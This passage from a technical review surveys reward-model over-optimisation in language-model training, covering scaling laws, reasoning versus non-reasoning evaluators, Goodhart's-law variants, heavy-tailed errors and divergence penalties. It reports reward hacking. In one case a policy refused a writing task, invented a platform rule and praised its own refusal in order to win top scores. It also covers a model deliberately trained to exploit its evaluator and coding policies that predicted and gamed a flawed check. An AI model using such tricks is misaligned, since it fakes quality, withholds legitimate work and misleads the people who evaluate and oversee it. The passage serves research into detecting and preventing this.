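Both limits apply, so the smaller one determines the largest possible gain. The proof still works if the labels are noisy.

Suppose *p*M is 1,000. The logarithm is then 7.6, so optimising beyond 7.6 nats brings no further benefit, and the gain can't exceed 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise these limits to 9.9 nats and 4.5σ, increasing the maximum gain by only 14%. Under this law, improving results through data alone soon requires a very large number of extra comparisons.

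The paper also proves that some policies come close to the limit. If the developer compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, they learn the whole ranking, and the policy can pick the best suitable response. But this method only guarantees a gain based on the logarithm of √M, which is half the logarithm of M. The theory therefore leaves the right divergence budget uncertain by a factor of about two.

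To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any n.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and log M for 99.0%. The number of comparisons, M, accounted for only 57.1%, and √M for 80.3%. When noise changed about a third of the labels, log M did slightly better than √log M for this proxy (95.4% against 95.1%). For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M did significantly better than log M, though by less than one percentage point in the 4-billion-parameter case with reweighted samples.

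Such close results are to be expected, because a graph of √log M against log M, where M is the number of comparisons, is nearly straight between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It deviates from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise. The experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but much weaker evidence for the square root.

The researchers increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. More varied prompts may therefore have helped as much as more comparisons did. The proof also doesn't match the experiment very well. In its simplified model, the developer learns nothing about other responses from comparisons, whereas a real evaluator is useful because it generalises to responses it has never seen. Gold scores were also not normally distributed for the four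 prompts the researchers examined.

They repeated the test with a second optimisation method and got similar fits, but this method only reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to approximate the KL-penalised optimum. They did not train a policy, and no people labelled comparisons. The formula also describes the best gain at a well-chosen n, and a developer without gold scores would have to guess that n.

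### Evaluators that reason before judging

Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that evaluators are more accurate on benchmarks when they reason before giving a verdict. Two studies in 2026 tested whether reasoning evaluators also withstand more optimisation, and reached opposite conclusions.

The first, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then underwent reinforcement learning. The researchers used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these evaluators for up to 1,200 steps.

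Every policy trained against an evaluator that didn't reason ended up over-optimised. Most reached the maximum proxy score of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. A larger evaluator delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, as Gao and colleagues had found, but even an evaluator with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the fall.

With reasoning evaluators of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. These curves alone are not enough to show that reasoning solved over-optimisation.

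A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters was asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. It refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned this request. The gold evaluator gave it 9 out of 9. The researchers checked about 100 of this policy's responses and found the same trick throughout. They rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but it still worked.

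The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative writing part, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It had learned to produce outputs that mislead evaluators in general, including the one used as ground truth.

The evaluators' agreement with the gold evaluator on ordinary responses did not predict any of this:

| Evaluator | Agreement with gold evaluator (maximum 100) | Gold score late in training |
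|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, imitates gold evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | Still rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, imitates gold evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | Still rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 85.1 | Over-optimised |

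The result depended on whether the evaluator had learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that it picked up the gold evaluator's weaknesses along with its judgment, so a trick that worked on one also worked on the other. But policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning evaluator trained this way still got worse by the gold score, though less severely than those trained against an evaluator of the same size that didn't reason. Evaluators that wrote only short reasoning did worse than those that reasoned at length.

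In the second study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that reasoning usually made results worse. Their policies wrote short stories. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on Reddit votes and gave verdicts without reasoning. They trained smaller evaluators, with and without reasoning, on its choices, and trained the policies with a version of DPO that keeps sampling new pairs of stories from the current policy and has the evaluator pick the better one.

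At every size, the reasoning evaluators were more accurate on human-written stories than the non-reasoning ones. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the non-reasoning evaluator reached a higher peak score from the gold evaluator. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The policies trained against non-reasoning evaluators also lost less after their peak, an average of 60 points compared with 130 for those trained against reasoning evaluators.

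In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning evaluator, that evaluator's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over the last 140 steps, while the gold evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 502. A fall of that size means the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier version's stories to the later version's about 85% of the time.

More training could make an evaluator less useful. A reasoning evaluator saved after 250 training steps produced a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, although the earlier version was less accurate (79.2% compared with 82.3%). This is further evidence against judging an evaluator's robustness by its test results alone.

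Larger policies also reached their peak sooner when trained against a reasoning evaluator. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, but they compared policies at equal divergence, not at equal numbers of steps. A larger policy may move further with each step.

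Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of evaluator with different methods, so reasoning may not be responsible for the difference. Their follow-up test also casts doubt on the difference itself. A different judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, compared the best stories from both kinds of training and preferred those from training with the non-reasoning evaluators in only 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give. The gold evaluator also missed that 94% of the stories from one of the supposedly better policies opened with the same line, because a judge that sees only two stories at a time can't detect such repetition.

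The two studies' results may conflict less than they seem to, because in both, policies got higher gold scores when they were trained against evaluators that resembled the gold evaluator. The gold evaluator reasoned in the first study, where reasoning evaluators did better, but not in the second, where evaluators that answered immediately did better. Raychev and colleagues raise this resemblance as a possible explanation for part of their own result. Neither study establishes which kind of evaluator leads to responses that people would prefer.

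Using several gold evaluators from different companies can reduce dependence on any one of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked their policies with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained the policies to answer medical and scientific questions, and scored each response by the weighted share of written criteria it met. They used a weak training evaluator (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b).

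Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training evaluator had newly counted as met were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak evaluator, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With the strong evaluator, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The true rates are probably higher, because a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if all three panel members rejected it.

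On the medical questions, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all showed about the same increase under the weak evaluator. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, and extends it to a newer type of evaluator and a wider range of policies. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed that quality fell. The policy trained against the weak evaluator peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained against the strong evaluator was still improving.

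Even a panel's verdict depends on what it is asked to judge. Strong models preferred the policy trained against the strong evaluator to its starting model when they applied the written criteria, but preferred the starting model when they judged overall quality without the criteria. Training had made the responses more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

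## Why the true score stalls or falls

In most of these experiments the true score climbs, flattens and then drops while the proxy score keeps rising. A full explanation has to account for the climb as well as the drop. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, list four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal:

- Regressional: selecting for a high measurement also selects for noise in the measurement.
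- Extremal: optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone changes a feature that goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims exploits the measure.

Gao and colleagues applied this list to evaluators. The simplest kind of noise explains part of the curve, but not the fall.

### Selecting for noise

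Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent random error that averages zero, and both follow normal distributions. A response with a high proxy score then owes it partly to quality and partly to luck. Its expected true score is

mean + (proxy score − mean) × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true score across responses and N is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a response with a proxy score 4 points above the mean is on average only 2 points above it in true quality. If the error's variance is a quarter of the true score's, the fraction is 0.8 and the expected true score is 3.2 points above the mean.

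This explains why the proxy score overstates the improvement, but not why the true score would fall. The fraction is always positive, so a response with a proxy score of 6 is still better, on average, than one with a score of 4. Gao and colleagues point out that if noise of this kind were the only problem, their gold scores would have risen throughout. But the proxy score rises faster than the gold score from the beginning, and they attribute the difference between the two initial slopes to selection for noise.

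Normally distributed errors that depend on quality don't produce the curve either. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the true score and the error be correlated but jointly normal. They prove that the true score still rises without limit if it varies more than the error. The proxy gradually stops indicating which of the top-scoring responses is best, but selecting for it never does harm, so they call this case benign. If the error varies more than the true score and is strongly negatively correlated with it, the true score can fall, but then it falls from the start. With joint normality, the expected true score is a linear function of the proxy score, so it can't rise and then fall.

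Errors with a different distribution can make the true score level off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with exponentially distributed errors, which become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in size. Once the proxy score passes 1, any further increase comes entirely from error, and the average true score stops improving. If the average error is 0.1, the average true score levels off at 0.90, so this example doesn't explain why the true score can fall.

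### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model learns from comparisons of ordinary responses, but optimising a policy against it makes unusual responses common. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons why a measure might fail under these conditions. It may rest on too simple a rule, such as "longer is better", which worked only over the range of lengths in the data. Or the relationship between the measure and what it is meant to track may change outside that range, as when an instrument gives wrong readings because the wind is stronger than it was built to measure.

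*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which the true score rises and then falls. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, and C has far more of that feature than A or B.

| Response | Probability under the starting model | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
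| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C is the worst response but has the highest proxy score. This error is easy to miss because the starting model rarely produces C. Across that model's responses, the correlation between the proxy score and the true score is 0.88, and the evaluator would correctly rank about 92% of sampled pairs of different responses.

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β). With β = 0.1 and scores measured relative to A, A's factor is 1. B scores 0.14 less, so its factor is e^(−1.4), or about 0.25. C scores 0.02 more, so its factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these factors gives weights of 0.49, 0.121 and 0.024 for A, B and C, and dividing each weight by their total gives 77%, 19% and 4%. The same calculation with weaker penalties gives the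 rest of the table.

| Penalty strength β | A | B | C | Average proxy score | Average true score | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 90% | under 0.1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 0.005 | 31% | under 0.1% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

The true score improves at first because the evaluator correctly scores A above B, and that gap is seven times as large as the one between C and A, so moving probability from B to A is initially the main way to raise the proxy score. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way left to raise the proxy score is to move probability from A to C, which lowers the true score. The true score peaks at about 0.86, near β = 0.035. Below a β of about 0.008, the policy is worse than the starting model.

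Gans chose these numbers to illustrate the point, so they aren't evidence of how common such errors are. Gao and colleagues expect that their gold scores fell mainly because the evaluators failed outside their training data. They attribute most of the coefficient *b*, which bends their fitted curves downwards, to these failures. That would fit their finding that *b* shrinks smoothly as evaluators get larger, and Anthropic's finding that its evaluators became less accurate among high-scoring responses. But Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, for example by checking which kinds of response the evaluators overrated after the peak.

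### Features that accompany quality

A reward model can also go wrong by learning a real correlation. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may reward length, which a policy can add without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect this to affect the measured curves much as noise in the reward model does, with the true score rising less than the proxy score.

For the true score to fall, increasing the rewarded feature has to reduce something else that matters. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a proxy that covers only some of the features that matter. If every feature has diminishing returns, and more of one increasingly comes at the expense of the others, then optimising the proxy can push the true score arbitrarily low. Something similar could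 happen in text, because a response has limited room and a reader has limited patience. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on written criteria became more complete but less accurate and less concise, which fits this account.

An evaluator can make a feature more common without preferring it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied policies whose better responses also tended to have an unrelated trait, such as a particular keyword. Four outside evaluators showed no preference for the keyword itself, but in best-of-n sampling they gave higher average scores to responses that contained it, because those responses were better. Selecting the highest-scoring responses therefore made the keyword more common. The true score need not fall in such a case, but the policy acquires an unwanted habit, and testing the evaluator for a preference for the keyword would not reveal the problem.

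### Policies that predict their evaluator

So far, the policy has not needed any information about the evaluator, because training samples responses and makes those that benefit from the evaluator's errors more common. A more capable policy might predict what its evaluator will accept and write responses to suit. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to the story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

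Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were not capable enough to predict an evaluator's weaknesses, and they warned that their fitted laws might break down for models that were. One reason is that trial and error finds weaknesses gradually, whereas a policy that can predict them could start using one as soon as it becomes useful. The true score might then drop suddenly, with no gradual flattening beforehand as a warning.

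For an auditing study published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit its evaluator's errors. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing errors that evaluators supposedly make, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents. Several teams then investigated the model without being told its objective, and most of them identified it. The study is evidence that a language model can learn to exploit its evaluator in a general way, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce this behaviour, because the researchers induced it deliberately.

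*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looked for signs of it in models trained on coding tasks with a flawed check. Two language models scored each policy's written reasoning on whether it contained an assessment of whether the program did what the task intended, a prediction of what the check would accept, and a usable gap between the two. Base models of 7–8 billion parameters from three families (Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3) ended training with similar results and hacked the check at rates between 45% and 50%. The paper's overall measure of the tendency was higher in each model's instruction-tuned version than in its base version, with the largest difference in Llama 3 (0.82 against 0.65). Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what produced an answer, but it did contain predictions about the check even though no one had trained the models on documents about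 evaluators.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Another approach is to consider how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since a few people have thousands of times the average, while height is light-tailed, since nobody is twice as tall as average.

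Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the starting model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve any average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, for some number *c*. Each of those responses scores at least *t*, so together they contribute at least *c* to the average. As *t* increases, the policy has to produce them less often, and the divergence shrinks towards zero.

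The table shows this calculation for *c* = 10 and two distributions of scores. The probability of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−*t*) in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold *t* | How often the policy exceeds it | Divergence if heavy-tailed (nats) | Divergence if light-tailed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
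| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average proxy score rises by about 10 points or more. With the heavy-tailed distribution, the last policy behaves exactly like the starting model except that one in 100,000 responses has a proxy score above a million. If the true score is light-tailed, such a small divergence from the starting model can't improve it noticeably. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the proxy score grows without limit while the true score doesn't improve.

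The theorem shows that such policies exist, but doesn't imply that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues say the result depends on how training proceeds. They think the divergence would more likely grow along with the proxy score, which leaves room for the true score to improve. A developer can also rule the problem out by capping the proxy score, but a cap has drawbacks where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with financial returns. A trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

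They found a similar pattern for a simpler kind of optimisation, which samples only from responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true score of the selected responses eventually returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. Nearly every response that clears a very high threshold does so because of an enormous error, so being slightly better or worse makes almost no difference to its chances. Pure noise of this kind can therefore make the true score rise and then fall, though not below where it began.

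Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result. If the error and the true score are independent and both light-tailed, and the true score has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true score rise without limit. Sampling above a threshold gives the same result if large errors are rare enough, which requires a thinner tail than the exponential one that produced the plateau above.

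El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how much selection it takes before heavy-tailed errors do harm. By their rule of thumb, if the proxy and true scores have a correlation of 0.99, selecting a smaller fraction than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Best-of-7 selects roughly the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

### Whether real evaluators have heavy tails

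Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores were close to a normal distribution, and so were Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but nobody would start training from a policy that produces random tokens.

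Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also used a search method, designed for attacking language models, to find sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and raise the average proxy score by less than 0.03. Ordinary selection would raise the score far more for the same divergence.

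These results suggest light tails, but they come from only two small evaluators. The researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible token sequences, so they may have missed some with extreme scores. They also measured the proxy score rather than the error, although a heavy-tailed error would normally give the proxy score a heavy tail too.

The measurements suggest that reward models' errors are light-tailed. If those errors were also independent of the true score, optimisation should keep improving the true score, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not.

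The assumption that the evaluator's error is independent of the true score is hard to defend for text. An evaluator that overrates confident falsehoods, for example, makes its largest errors on bad responses. Kwa and colleagues use an artificial example to show how much this dependence matters. True scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 when the true score is between −1 and 1. The noise averages zero at every true score, and neither the true scores nor the noise is heavy-tailed.

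Among responses with a proxy score of 2, the average true score is about 0.87. At a proxy score of 3 it is 0.45, and at 4 it is 0.29. Responses with a true score of 4 are so rare that nearly all responses with a proxy score of 4 are ordinary ones with a large error. The true score can therefore fall even when the errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on the quality of the response.

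The true score can fall to its minimum if the errors are heavy-tailed and larger for worse responses. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example where this happens, and the score falls faster when the error's tail is *lighter*, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. Tail thickness is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows which responses have the large errors.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

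Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise by any method and to any extent. They call a proxy unhackable if it and the true score never rank two policies in opposite orders. Raising the average proxy score can then never lower the average true score.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

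Far fewer proxies are safe when policies choose at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true score does or gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average score is a sum weighted by the policy's probabilities. Unless the proxy and true scores are essentially rescaled copies of each other, some small change in the probabilities will raise one sum and lower the other.

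Even a proxy that ranks every individual response correctly can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose three responses have true scores of 3, 2 and 0, and proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average true score of 2 and an average proxy score of 1. A policy that gives the best response half the time and the worst response the other half averages 1.5 on both scores. The second policy therefore has a higher average proxy score than the first, but a lower average true score.

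The theorem still holds when restricted to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. But the paper also proves that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof needs one more condition, which fails only in degenerate cases. The finite result gives little reassurance about training, because training adjusts probabilities continuously rather than choosing from a finite list.

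A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. In the three-response example, fully optimising the proxy would still lead to the best response. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would probably never encounter. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if the proxy undervalues doing so. However, the theorem means that a developer can't hope to make an evaluator safe under unlimited optimisation without making it essentially perfect.

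### Low average error and bad policies

Developers usually test an evaluator by its average error on responses like those in its training data. A good result on this test does not guarantee that optimising against the evaluator will improve the policy. In the example from Gans, the evaluator ranked 92% of pairs correctly, but strong optimisation still produced a policy worse than the starting model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a more extreme case, in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality, but extreme errors are more common among worse responses. Optimisation then drives the true score down without limit.

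The average hides these errors because it weights each response by how often it appears in the test data, and optimisation changes those weights. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so it multiplies the average size of the error by at most n. If the average is 0.01 for the starting model's responses, it is at most 0.16 for the responses best-of-16 returns. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can change the weights much more. In Gans's example, the optimal policy at β = 0.005 gives the overrated response about 35 times as often as the starting model does.

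Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a reward model's average error is sufficiently small, the optimised policy will be close to the best possible. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic distributions of training data for which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a very poor policy. They found that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model.

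## Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting model

A developer who can't remove a reward model's errors can still try to keep the policy away from responses where they occur. Reward models are trained mostly on comparisons of responses from the starting model or similar models, so a policy that stays close to the starting model should mostly give responses that the reward model can score accurately, though it is difficult to decide what counts as close.

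### The KL penalty and early stopping

The simplest method is early stopping. The developer saves the policy at intervals during training, estimates the true score of each saved version, and keeps the best one. The KL penalty instead limits the policy during training, and the policy settles where moving further from the starting model would increase the penalty more than the reward.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty achieves anything that early stopping doesn't. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths, and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's divergence from its starting model. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, at a point that an unpenalised run also passed through. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between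 the two was larger for penalised policies.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. PPO also limits how fast the policy changes, which indirectly slows its drift from the starting model. The researchers don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did.

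If the penalty and early stopping are equivalent, early stopping takes less compute, because one run produces all the versions of the policy to choose from, whereas tuning β takes a new run for each value. Both methods need some estimate of the true score, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true score has peaked.

Later evidence suggests that a KL penalty isn't always equivalent to early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. The policy's responses beat the reference responses 44.2% of the time without a KL penalty and 52.8% of the time with one. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, the two win rates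 should have been about the same. The penalised figure is the best result from several penalty strengths, which inflates it somewhat, but probably not by eight points.

### Why chi-squared divergence punishes rare responses harder

KL divergence averages logarithms, which grow slowly, so a huge increase in the probability of a very rare response adds little. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to old probability itself and subtracts one:

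χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] − 1 = Σ (π(*y*) − π₀(*y*))² / π₀(*y*).

A response that has become 100 times as likely counts as 4.6 in the KL average and as 100 in the chi-squared average. The table compares the two measures when one response becomes more likely and the probabilities of the others shrink in proportion.

| Change in one response's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
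|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 0.0001% to 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |

A KL penalty is the same for the first two changes, although the second is much riskier. The evaluator's training data probably includes many responses like one that the starting model gives half the time, and few or none like one it gives once in a thousand times. Penalising chi-squared divergence also rules out the exploits that heavy-tailed errors make possible at low KL divergence. The policy described earlier gives a response with a proxy score above a million once in 100,000 times. Its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

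### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to prove a lower limit on how much the true score improves. They define a reasonable proxy as one that is *r*-correlated, meaning that its scores have a positive correlation *r* with the true scores across the starting model's responses. Such a proxy can be badly wrong about responses that the starting model rarely or never gives.

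An evaluator that is accurate on ordinary responses meets this definition. For example, if its mean squared error on the starting model's responses is 10% of the variance of the true score, the correlation is at least 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking has occurred when the optimised policy's average true score falls below the starting model's. This is narrower than over-optimisation, because a policy can be well past its peak true score and still be better than the starting model.

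To derive the limit, let T be a response's true score and P its proxy score, each measured in standard deviations above or below the starting model's average. Across the starting model's responses, T and P both average 0 and have a variance of 1, and the product PT averages *r*. Let D = P − *r*T, the part of the proxy score that the true score doesn't account for. D also averages 0 across these responses, and its variance is 1 + *r*² − 2*r*² = 1 − *r*².

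Under the optimised policy, the average of D is

Σ π(*y*) D(*y*) = Σ (π(*y*) − π₀(*y*)) D(*y*).

The two sides are equal because the right-hand side only subtracts the starting model's average, which is zero. Each term on the right is the product of √π₀(*y*) D(*y*) and (π(*y*) − π₀(*y*))/√π₀(*y*). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The first sum of squares is the variance of D, and the second is the chi-squared divergence, so

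average of D ≤ √((1 − *r*²) χ²).

Substituting P − *r*T for D and rearranging gives the result:

average of T ≥ [ average of P − √((1 − *r*²) χ²) ] / *r*.

A developer can't compute the left-hand side but can maximise the right-hand side, which is the proxy score minus a penalty. The penalty can be weaker when the proxy is better, because the factor √(1 − *r*²) falls from 0.6 at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.14 at 0.99. The right-hand side is zero for the starting model, so a policy that maximises it can't be worse than the starting model.

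Gans's example of three responses shows how informative the limit can be. The correlation there is 0.88, and applying the formula to the KL-penalised policies from the earlier table gives these figures:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in true score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | at least +0.06 | +0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 1.15 | at least +0.09 | +0.11 |
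| 0.005 | 2.30 | 23 | at least −0.20 | −0.19 |

In the last row, the policy gives the overrated response 69% of the time instead of 2%. This change accounts for almost all of the chi-squared divergence, and the formula correctly no longer guarantees an improvement.

In practice, the right penalty depends on *r*, which a developer can only estimate. The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, so the arbitrary constant that an evaluator adds to each prompt's scores can lower the correlation without affecting training. The formula may also be too cautious to be useful. For every value of *r* below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both scores, but the formula guarantees no improvement for any policy.

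The test of this idea used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy evaluator and an 8-billion-parameter gold evaluator. The chi-squared penalty used the divergence itself instead of its square root, so the test followed the theory only loosely. The starting model had a gold score of 16.37. Without a penalty, the median score over five training runs fell to 9.16. The median was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty.

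The difference of 0.13 is small. The stronger argument for chi-squared is that its strength was easier to set. It beat the starting model at all five tested strengths between 0.0008 and 0.08, while the KL penalty beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08. The chi-squared results also varied less. GPT-4o-mini preferred the chi-squared policies to the starting model between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. With the KL penalty, the median was similar, at 51.5%, but in one run the figure fell to 12%.

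For agents that take a series of actions, the effect of the penalty also depends on what it applies to. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a policy gave insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy score put too much weight on its cost. A policy could choose doses close to the starting policy's at every step and still let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. With penalties on the choice of dose, the true score never rose above the starting policy's, which was about −73,000. A chi-squared penalty on the combinations of glucose level and dose that the policy reached raised the score to about −48,000. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, but they may differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

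### Staying within the evaluator's training data

A limit on distance from the starting model restricts the policy equally in every direction, so it stops the policy from reaching distant responses that the reward model can judge well and may still allow nearby ones that the reward model can't. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to identify directly which responses the reward model can judge reliably.

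The evaluator used by Dai and colleagues keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the new one that produces the score. While the score layer learns from comparisons, the original layer learns to predict the next token of the responses in those comparisons. It can then estimate how likely any token is, at any point in a response, in the evaluator's training data. They call a token supported if this probability is above zero, and a response supported if all its tokens are. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a cut-off.

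To test whether support matters, each response that a policy gave during training was paired with one from the starting model. The evaluator agreed with the gold evaluator on 75.91% of pairs involving supported responses, about as often as on its test data, but on only 58.10% of pairs involving unsupported responses. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

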